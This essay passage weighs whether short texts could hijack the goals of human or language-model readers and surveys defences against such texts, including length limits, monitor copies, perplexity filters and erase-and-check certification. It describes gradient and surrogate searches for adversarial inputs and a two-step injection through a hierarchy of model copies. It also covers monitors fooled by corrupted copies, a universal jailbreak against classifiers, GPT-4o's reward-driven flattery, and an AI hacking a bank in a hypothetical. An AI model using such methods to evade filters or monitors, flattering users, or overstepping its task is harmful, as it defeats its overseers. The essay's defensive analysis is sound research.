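Nobody can calculate a gradient through a reader's brain, so finding which changes strengthen a text's effect on people would require showing them the altered versions and watching what they do.

Testing texts on people would be slower than testing them on a language model, which replies within seconds. The pharmacies waited up to three months to see who got vaccinated. Confirming a change of goals would take at least as long, because most of the opinion changes that researchers have measured fade within months. A language model also starts every trial in the same state, but people remember what they have read, so someone who has already received a hundred attempts to change his goals may respond differently to the next one than he would have at the start.

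People can also learn to resist. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise that taught people how developers train language models. Their odds of being persuaded afterwards were 42 per cent lower than a control group's, although the result was only just statistically significant. If a search harmed people, the victims and their families would talk about it, which would give others a much better reason to be wary.

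### What a platform could test in a year

People's reactions are also noisy, because many of them would have done what a message recommends anyway. To measure its effect, a searcher has to compare its readers with a control group. The usual standards are a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and to meet them each group needs about this many people:

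n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the share who would act without the message, and δ is the size of the effect. If 30 per cent would act anyway and the message adds one percentage point, n is about 34,000.

A platform with three billion users, each reading one test message a day, would collect about 1.1 trillion readings a year, enough to test 32 million messages against a shared control group. There are about 10^93 coherent texts, so the platform would have tested one in every 3 × 10^85. About 800,000 useless messages would look effective by chance, but the platform could rule them out with relatively few additional readings by retesting the messages that seemed to work.

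A text that changed most readers' goals would be much easier to detect than a one-point effect, so the platform might show each text to only one person and test 1.1 trillion texts a year. People have already read about 90,000 times as many short texts, if the earlier guess of 10^17 is right. A year of blind search would therefore add almost nothing to what we already know from history about ordinary texts, though it could try texts that nobody would write.

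Guided search would take far fewer tests. On the optimistic extrapolation given earlier, a search in stages would need about 37,000 tests to reach a text as rare as one in 10^40. At 34,000 readers per test, that is about 1.2 billion readings, which this platform gets in less than half a day. Telling apart effects that differ by a tenth of a point would take 100 times as many readers, or about six weeks of the platform's readings.

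So a platform of this size would have enough readers, but the search might take too long. The stages have to run one after another, so about 40 stages of three months each would take ten years. The search also makes progress only if texts with small effects lead to texts with larger ones. A reminder that gets one more person in 100 to a pharmacy isn't obviously a step towards a text that makes someone abandon his goals, and if no such path exists, the search will find only better reminders.

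### How well language models predict people

A surrogate would remove most of these obstacles, because it answers in seconds, starts each trial fresh and can't warn anyone. The most ambitious surrogates are digital twins, which are language models given enough information about one real person to answer questions as that person would.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes AI twins of 1,052 American adults, built from two-hour interviews. The twins predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and beliefs. The people took the survey again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

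| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A twin given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| A twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently the person repeats their own answers. But in five economic games played for real money, no twin predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone made the average choice, and the interviews didn't help. Someone searching for texts that change behaviour would need to predict what people do, as in the games.

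Results on unfamiliar questions are also weaker. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people whose digital twins were built from their earlier answers to more than 500 questions. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 74.8 per cent. The same model scored 73.4 per cent when given no information about the person, and random answers scored 62.9 per cent. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

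Even the average answer of all the twins was only about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people. Some of this error would cancel out in a comparison of two messages, but it is very large relative to an effect of one percentage point.

Language models' high scores in some studies come mostly from predicting what people in general will say. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separated each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. The models' predictions explained 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of the variation in these deviations. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone scored higher than the language model.

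When about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, 61 per cent of the variation in how they deviated from the typical answer was stable. The rest may be noise, which no model can predict. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58 per cent. Training two models on people's answers made them worse at recovering it.

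Newer studies have similar findings. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites tests in which training a language model to be a chatbot made it less like people, and telling it to play a particular person didn't improve its predictions of individuals. Current surrogates are therefore moderately useful for predicting averages and poor at predicting one person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that existing tests also don't establish how many trials on real people a digital twin could replace.

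### Why a hard search finds the surrogate's errors

The score that a surrogate gives a text is the text's true effect on people plus an error. A search that picks the highest score favours texts with large errors as well as texts with large effects, which is the winner's curse again. If effects and errors both follow bell curves, and the correlation between scores and true effects is r, then a text whose score is z standard deviations above average has, on average, a true effect of:

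r × z standard deviations above average

The text that a surrogate scores highest out of 10^93 would score about 20.5 standard deviations above average. If the surrogate's scores correlate with true effects on people at r = 0.2, that text's true effect would be about 4.1 standard deviations above average. Someone who could measure effects on people perfectly would do as well by testing about 30,000 texts. At r = 0.8 the true effect would be 16.4 standard deviations above average, so a good surrogate would help far more than a larger search. Nobody has measured r for texts that might change goals, and the twins' correlation of 0.20 compares people rather than texts.

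Bell curves are also a generous assumption. Suppose one text in a billion gets the highest possible score because of a flaw in the surrogate, and one in a trillion gets it because it works on people. A search of a million texts will probably find neither kind. A search of a quadrillion will find about a million texts that score highly because of the flaw and a thousand that work on people, all with the same score.

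Language models have flaws of this kind, such as the single word that made one classifier label almost every pair of sentences a contradiction. A search that tests texts on a language model instead of on people may therefore find texts that are hazardous only to language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured a similar effect. The researchers used one model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its judgments. As they optimized text harder against an imitation, the scores it gave kept rising, but the scores from the original model rose at first and then fell.

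A surrogate can also miss real human weaknesses. The digital twins were too rational. In a new experiment, they didn't show people's usual tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected, but they showed it strongly in a famous experiment. Peng and colleagues think the famous experiment was probably in the model's training data. A surrogate that has learned human weaknesses from published research will be least reliable on undiscovered weaknesses, which a search for unprecedented texts would need. Park and colleagues' twins also exaggerated the effects of five experiments, by a median factor of 4.9, although they ranked the effects quite well.

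A stand-in can also be harder to persuade than a person. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded people using methods that had failed on a program that made perfectly rational choices. The people hardly ever chose worse than the program would have. o3 likely succeeded partly because people were more cooperative in conversation, so it had less need to work out what they knew and wanted. A single short text can't benefit from that cooperation because it gets no reply.

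A searcher could reduce these errors by using several different surrogates, rejecting incoherent texts and testing the best candidates on people. The experiments with images are encouraging for such a searcher, since networks that resist adversarial examples were much better guides to human vision than ordinary networks. Nobody has shown the same for texts and goals. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models optimized to persuade simulated readers, but includes the caveat that the simulated reactions may not match those of real people.

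### Accidents, adversaries and self-repairing ideas

Udell fears that a search could find a hazardous text by accident, mainly if it goes far beyond what people already write. He would therefore forbid the copies in the hierarchy from running any unconstrained searches.

The obstacles to searching for texts that work on people mostly disappear in his own example, though, because the copies in a trained hierarchy are language models. Anyone who has their parameters can calculate gradients, run millions of trials and reset the reader after each one. The searcher can also test texts on the real reader instead of a surrogate, so the errors the search finds are the reader's own, which are the ones the searcher is looking for.

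This makes the reply about an outside adversary more serious. It describes a two-step attack in which an innocent-looking message leads one part of the hierarchy to produce a hazardous question for another part. A filter would have trouble recognizing the message, since the message itself needn't convert anyone. Udell's argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that no adversary has access, because access makes the search feasible for an adversary who would otherwise have only a poor surrogate.

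The reply about self-repairing patterns views the danger differently, comparing these patterns to attractors, which are states that a system returns to after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. If a text works only in its exact form and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each retelling unchanged, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten retellings and about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50. A self-repairing idea can survive indefinitely, but only if it fits the way people already think.

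Some old evidence for this in people comes from *Remembering* (1932), in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell unfamiliar stories from memory, each working from the previous person's version. The strange details tended to drop out or become more conventional. An alien idea would therefore have trouble spreading, even if it strongly affected its first reader.

Language models are a closer parallel to HCH. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other, they usually drifted towards gratitude and spiritual themes. The same drift appeared in about 13 per cent of longer test conversations where the model had a specific task or role. No adversary had searched for this pattern, and no single message caused it.

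For people, the evidence suggests that self-repairing patterns are more worrying than isolated strings. Ideologies and rumours have spread as such patterns many times, but nobody has documented a string that rewires its reader. Language models are vulnerable to both, and which matters more depends on whether an adversary is searching for harmful strings. According to the reply, attractors are at least easier to remove than adversarial examples, because changing how the system works can eliminate them.

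### One text for everyone or one for each person

In an online discussion among effective altruists, one commenter doubted that even a superintelligent system could write a standard message of 50 to 100 words much more powerful than today's most influential posts, because so few words leave little room for new ideas and millions of people already compete to write persuasive ones. The commenter thought a message written for one person could do far more, and might change their career or even drive them to suicide. Another participant thought such a message might work on a few very suggestible people, but would not change most people's deepest values. He wrote that an AI system could surely persuade him to buy a $50 product, but not to attack someone he loved.

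The vaccination studies are consistent with the doubt about universal messages, because their best texts were only slightly better than the average. Competition between posts is weaker evidence than it seems, because it mainly favors posts that people share, and a text could change its reader's goals without being worth sharing. But advertisers, recruiters and fraudsters have long chosen messages based on what readers do next, and they haven't found a sentence that works on nearly everyone.

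How well personal messages could work depends mainly on whether people differ in ways that a sender can discover. The work by Ahn and colleagues suggests that they differ a great deal, since the stable, question-specific part of their answers was about 8.5 times as large as their general tendency to answer high or low. But the models recovered only a tenth of that question-specific part. If reactions to messages resemble survey answers in this respect, a personal text could exploit a lot of variation between people, but current surrogates can't predict most of it.

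More general information about the person may not help much. In Peng and colleagues' data, a model that learned from other people's answers to the same question explained about twice as much of the deviations as the twin did. That method wouldn't work for a text that nobody has read, because there are no responses to learn from. Information about one specific weakness is much more useful, so a sender who has read someone's private messages about a debt may be better able to write a text that works on them than one who has their answers to 500 survey questions.

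In experiments on real readers, tailoring a message to the reader makes it somewhat more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalized messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential than generic ones. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a similar result for replies to hostile posts. But personalization added little in the large political experiments, and none of these studies tested the most worrying case, messages based on intimate knowledge of the reader.

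It would also be very hard to find such a text by trial and error. Someone who read 100 test messages a day would provide only 36,500 trials a year, each yielding a single noisy reaction, and he would change as he read them. A sender would therefore need to rely mostly on predicting which texts would work.

### Is superhuman persuasion possible?

The general argument for superhuman persuasion is that evolution shaped the brain for life in small groups and left it with shortcuts that others can exploit. The security specialist Bruce Schneier makes this case in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) and argues that computers increase the speed, scale and scope of such exploitation. He describes an experiment in which 26 people followed a robot's directions in a simulated emergency, although they had just seen it navigate badly. When it pointed to a dark room with no clear exit, most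 of them obeyed. A very short signal can evidently make people act against their interests if they trust its source, but nobody in the experiment acquired a new goal.

The best recent evidence on the same side is that the AI systems outperformed elite debaters in the 2026 experiments. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) also found that, in some conditions, models were more persuasive than people with an incentive to succeed.

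*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier comparisons and found practically no difference between models and people. The models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This average is partly out of date, since newer studies use stronger models and stronger human opponents. But the models' advantage over debaters disappeared when their messages were about as short as a person's and arrived about as slowly. For a text of tweet length, there is still no good evidence that any AI system persuades better than the best people.

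Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "superhuman". In one sense, an AI system is superhuman if it beats every human persuader by a few points, and such systems already exist for some political issues. In the other, it could make almost anyone do almost anything, which would require readers to have weaknesses that no human persuader has found. The first kind of system is only weak evidence that the second is possible, because a system that beats every human may still be close to the limit of what any text can do to a reader.

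A developer can optimize a system on real people without a surrogate or a gradient through the brain, and this is the most serious reason to expect more. It can reward the system for replies that users like and adjust its parameters accordingly, using ratings from millions of people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively, and it said that an extra reward based on users' ratings had probably contributed. In effect, this was a very large guided search against people. It exploited a familiar weakness, that people enjoy praise, and users noticed almost immediately. A much harder test would be to reward a system for changing what people do months later and for escaping notice, and no published experiment has tried this.

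## Does limiting the length of inputs make a reader safe?

Limiting the length of inputs makes a reader safer, but the limit has to be much shorter than a tweet and apply to everything the reader sees. A limit that short also takes away much of what the reader can do.

Christiano's proposal for HCH, a hierarchy in which copies of one person pass each other short questions, is the most developed of this kind. It limits how improbable a question can be rather than how long it can be. Short questions are usually, but not always, more probable than long ones.

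### Security amplification

Christiano distinguishes attacks from chance failures. His example of a chance failure is that on one day in a million, he has an urge to watch the world burn. Asking several copies of him the same question deals with this, because more than one of them is very unlikely to have the urge at once. It doesn't help against an attack, because an argument that turns one copy against the project will also turn the others. He calls the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members "security amplification".

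Christiano's solution requires a measure of how complex a question is. The overseers, who are people or models of people, answer questions in a hierarchy. They break each complex question into simpler ones until they reach questions too simple to divide. If these are all simpler than the simplest question that would compromise an overseer, an attacker can still submit a question complex enough to do so, but no overseer reads it whole. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Groups can take the place of individuals in a larger group, and he hopes that repeating this makes attacks too complex for anyone to find.

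Christiano's procedure, meta-execution, is meant to let copies of an overseer understand a text that none of them reads in full. Suppose the overseer fails whenever he sees one particular three-word phrase, and nobody knows which. Each word of an incoming text goes to a copy who sees only that word and can answer questions about it. Other copies work out how the words relate, for example that one of them negates the next. The copies also vary their own wording at random, so that an attacker can't easily steer one of them into producing the phrase. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible.

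Persuasive arguments are harder to handle. Some copies can check each step of an argument separately, while others check whether those checks together ought to convince anyone. A bad argument might pass every round of checking, and then more rounds wouldn't help. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example and wasn't sure that an argument that had passed so much scrutiny should count as an attack.

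### How to measure complexity

Christiano's provisional definition of the complexity of a question Q is:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability that an overseer with no malicious intent would choose Q if asked to pick a question at random. With logarithms to base 2, a question he would pick one time in a million has a complexity of about 20 bits. A common question of several words can therefore be less complex than a handful of random letters.

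Dividing a question doesn't always make it simpler. Christiano supposes that half the time, the overseer picks a question by imagining a larger one and choosing one of the N sub-questions it leads to. For a sub-question Q′ that could come from any of the larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, this gives:

µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

For example, someone might ask when an event happened to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If N is 16 and 100 equally likely questions lead to the same sub-question, the sub-question is at least 100/32 (about three) times as probable as each of them, and so at least 1.6 bits simpler. If only ten questions lead to it, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is any simpler. In general, the formula guarantees this only if someone who sees just the sub-question has less than one chance in 32 of guessing which question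 it came from.

Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected to find a better one. Nobody can calculate µ for a real person, although a language model's probabilities could serve as a substitute. The definition also doesn't guarantee that hazardous questions are improbable, so someone has to test the probable ones.

### Are 100 million questions safe?

To estimate how much testing is possible, Christiano assumes that the overseer is a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher, briefed about every danger the builders can think of. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspects that people who look for dangerous questions would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people who write at random. The two million would then include as many dangerous questions as 20 million to two billion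 random ones.

He therefore thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million (10^8) random questions contain an attack, and said he would be surprised if they did. He felt "pretty safe" relying on that many questions and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10^30, but wasn't sure where attacks would start to appear between those two numbers. These are one researcher's intuitions, and the multiplier of 10 to 1,000 is a guess.

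Testing every question on a list would be more reliable than testing a random sample of the same size, which would miss some. At most 10^8 questions can each have a probability of 10^-8 or more, because probabilities can't add up to more than one. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 830,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 400 people. Reading 10^30 questions at that rate would take about 4 × 10^24 working years.

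The main advantage of a tested list is that adding more copies wouldn't expose the hierarchy to anything new, because even a billion copies would all read questions from the same list. However, the testers need a way to recognize a successful attack, and a tester whose goals had changed might have a reason to hide it.

By these standards, a tweet is much too long. The middle estimate for 280 characters is 308 bits, or 10^93 coherent texts. By comparison, 10^30 texts correspond to about 100 bits, and 10^8 texts to about 27.

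### The limits in words and characters

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) converts Christiano's two numbers into more familiar units. The last row of the table corrects Saunders's figures for English.

| Kind of input | Amount at 10^8 | Amount at 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Random lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Words chosen freely from a list of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
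| Words of typical English, according to Saunders | 10 | 38 |
| Words of typical English, at 6 bits per word | 4 | 17 |

Saunders's range of 10 to 38 words seems to be a mistake. Those lengths correspond to 26.6 and 99.7 bits, or about 2.62 bits per word. Shannon's 1951 paper gives that figure as the number of bits per letter, which he obtained by dividing 11.82 bits per word by an average of 4.5 letters. At 1.1 bits per character, a typical word and the space after it carry about 6 bits, which gives a range of 4 to 17 words.

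The stricter limit of 26.6 bits may allow fewer than four words, because the opening of a text is the hardest part to predict. Shannon's figures for opening letters suggest that 26.6 bits covers only 10 to 18 letters, or two to four words.

Citing Saunders, Udell attributes to Christiano the view that the guaranteed safe length is about six common English words. But Saunders reports only the two numbers and his own conversions, and the only six among those is the number of pixels. It isn't clear how Udell got from there to six words. At 6 bits per word, six words allow about 7 × 10^10 sentences, roughly 700 times the 10^8 that Christiano felt safe with. If the words could come in any order, a vocabulary of 22 words would be enough to exceed 10^8.

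Udell agrees with the limit because he finds it hard to see how six common words could sway a thoughtful researcher. He suggests readers test this reasonable intuition by recalling the shortest argument that ever changed their mind about a moral question. But the test covers only arguments they have already met, and a six-word threat could rely on facts the reader already knows.

### Replacing the overseer with a table

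Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can read anything that fits in a period of 15 minutes to a day. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, though he can pass longer material to other copies of himself without looking at it.

Because the set of possible inputs is finite, the builders could record the low-bandwidth overseer's answer to each one and replace him with a lookup table. With 10^8 inputs and answers of 280 characters, the table would take up about 28 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. An input can't corrupt a table, and the builders could inspect any entry. But Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that a huge collection of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

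A hierarchy of tables can be unsafe even if each table is safe. One critic of meta-execution argued that enough simple overseers passing material to each other could probably carry out any computation, so a suitable input might make them run an attacker's program. Attackers already exploit ordinary software in a similar way, by chaining together individually harmless fragments of its own code. Overseers who see only small pieces may also be less able to notice such an attack.

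### Short messages add up

A limit on each message is much weaker than a limit on everything a reader sees. Four messages from a set of 10^8 already allow 10^32 combinations, more than the number Christiano considered unsafe. An overseer who receives one question, sends out ten and reads the answers has read 11 messages, which allow 10^88 combinations, close to the estimated number of coherent tweets. The persuasion experiments with conversations and Wolf and colleagues' theorem about language models suggest that such accumulation can affect both kinds of reader.

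If the limit of 10^8 applied to all 11 messages together, each could be only one of about five possible messages. The builders could instead make each copy forget everything after one message, but then nobody would remember the question when the answers arrived. A note to remind the next copy would also be a message, so it would have to count towards the limit.

Udell hopes that a tight limit will at least stop a converted copy from passing on the hazardous text. It would slow the copy down, since the copy would have to split a typical 280-character text into about 12 messages of 27 bits. But the copy could do damage without converting anyone. A single dishonest "yes" or "no" may be enough, and no length limit can prevent that.

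### What a tight limit costs

People use a lot of knowledge that they can't put into words, and they can often use it only when they see a task whole. Translation is the standard example. Under security amplification, no translator would see an entire sentence, so the translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might not know French at all and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss, but he hopes the system could still learn to use outside sources well, including human translators, and eventually recover most of the lost ability.

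The researcher Wei Dai objected that overseers would lose more than specialist skills, because understanding what somebody wants also relies on knowledge that people can't easily explain. An overseer who sees only a few words at a time will tend to take requests literally and miss ambiguities. The system could try to learn what it lacks from people outside, but Dai argued that this brings back the original problem, since large pieces of text might corrupt those people and small ones wouldn't convey enough. Dai gave the example of an AI system that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence rather than loyalty, and hoped that larger groups of overseers would become competent enough to avoid it.

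Christiano has some informal evidence that a reader can learn a lot from small pieces. According to Saunders, Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows to a judge who can't see it. One debater might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with a claim about the angle between two lines. The argument narrows until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought that an honest debater could win quite easily. A commenter replied that this works only for differences people can describe. Most people can tell apart photographs of two friends who look alike, but few could say how.

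Another suggestion in the comments was to use high-bandwidth overseers only once, to design good rules for the low-bandwidth ones. A hierarchy of 10^15 overseers might be large enough to design the rules and still be unlikely to run into an attack, even if one of 10^20 would be likely to. But if the smaller hierarchy were corrupted, its rules could contain a text that corrupts whoever checks them.

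### Rulebooks and monitors

Besides limiting length, Udell would give the researcher a rulebook during training. The rules would forbid unconstrained searches and require him to answer political and decision-theoretic questions by saying that he can't safely answer them. The model should then learn to follow the same rules.

A commenter replied that it might not, because the model could later face stronger reasons to break a rule than any in its training, and the training examples wouldn't settle what it should do. Another asked whether such a hierarchy could ever help with moral and social progress, since those questions are unavoidably political. Udell accepted that it couldn't, and would leave those questions to a more capable system built later. He was more worried about giving up decision theory, because the remaining work on alignment will plausibly require it.

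He also proposes monitors, extra copies who read the others' transcripts and remove any copy whose goals seem to have changed. This would roughly double the resources needed to run the hierarchy. But a monitor has the same weaknesses as the copy he is checking, and the transcript may contain the text that changed that copy's goals. In another version, which Udell credits to Saunders, two AI assistants argue before a human judge about whether a question is too manipulative to read. One respondent pointed out that an assistant wins by convincing the judge, whether honestly or not, so the judge needs the same protection as the original reader.

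### Testing every very short input to a language model

If the inputs to a language model are short enough, developers could in principle test every one. The table assumes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and the generous rate of a billion tests a second.

| Length in tokens | Number of inputs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | less than a millisecond |
| 2 | 4 × 10^10 | 40 seconds |
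| 3 | 8 × 10^15 | 3 months |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 51,000 years |
| 58 (a typical tweet) | about 10^307 | never |

Three tokens of ordinary English come to about 14 characters. Testing every input of one or two tokens is still worthwhile, since some known triggers are that short. The resulting guarantee covers all inputs of that length, but only for one version of the model, with the same instructions and no earlier conversation. It also depends on a program that can recognize harmful replies, because nobody could read billions of them.

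### Rejecting improbable text

A filter can reject texts that no one would ordinarily write. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested this idea with GPT-2. The perplexity of a text of t tokens is:

exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

The probability p is what GPT-2 assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 1,000 equally likely options. The logarithm of the perplexity, multiplied by the number of tokens t, is Christiano's k with a language model in place of the overseer. A perplexity filter therefore limits the average complexity per token, not the complexity of the whole text.

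Alon and Kamfonas used a published algorithm to generate 1,407 attacks, most of them a harmful request followed by gibberish. Nearly 90 per cent had a perplexity above 1,000. But so did some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they collected, especially very short ones and those with code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English. A simple perplexity threshold would therefore reject many innocent users. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier to consider length as well as perplexity, and in their test it caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks. It missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, because these read like normal text.

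This kind of filter takes little compute but guarantees little. A filter that accepts perplexities up to 1,000 could let through as many as 1,000^58, or 10^174, texts of 58 tokens. An attacker who knows about the filter can also search for attacks that read more naturally. Alon and Kamfonas cite an improved filter that blocked 80 per cent of attacks designed to get past it but also rejected about 7 per cent of harmless prompts. Very short triggers may be the hardest for their own classifier to catch, since it avoids false alarms partly by accepting short, odd prompts.

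### Certified checks

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind succeeds more than a stated share of the time. The best-known example for language models is erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). It assumes that the attacker disguises a harmful request by adding at most d tokens. The defence runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on versions with up to d tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

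This works because one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the attack fails whatever tokens were added. Kumar and colleagues used the model Llama 2 as the filter and allowed up to 20 added tokens at the end of the prompt. They certified that the method would catch 92 per cent of the harmful requests in their test set, and it accepted 94 per cent of safe prompts.

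The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. If they all come at the end, 20 added tokens require 21 checks. If they can be anywhere, five added tokens in a 58-token prompt require about five million. More checks also mean more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

The certificate applies only to inputs that disguise a recognizably harmful request. A trigger that contains no request, or a text that harms its reader through an argument, might look harmless however many tokens the defence erases. An attacker can also reword the request until the filter no longer recognizes it.

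### How well can filters work?

Even a better filter has theoretical limits if it is weaker than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption. Roughly, the attacker hides a request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. A developer could give the filter as much computing power as the model, but it would then be just as expensive to run.

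A length limit may help here, because the puzzle and the hidden request have to fit within it. But the theorem doesn't establish how short the limit would have to be, and an attacker might spread the puzzle over several messages. The theorem also shows only that such models exist, not that every model is vulnerable.

In practice, filters can stop most known attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters on a model's inputs and outputs reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The filters required about 24 per cent more computation and refused very few additional harmless requests. However, in a public challenge soon afterwards, four people got past every stage, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

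Tests against existing attacks can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks against 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers all attacks of the stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet.

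As of 2026, no certificate seems to cover every possible 280-character input to a large language model. Exhaustive testing can't provide one, and erase-and-check covers only disguised requests. The remaining possibility is the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which estimates rare failures from a model's internal structure. ARC's rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This work has not yet been extended from simple networks to transformers.
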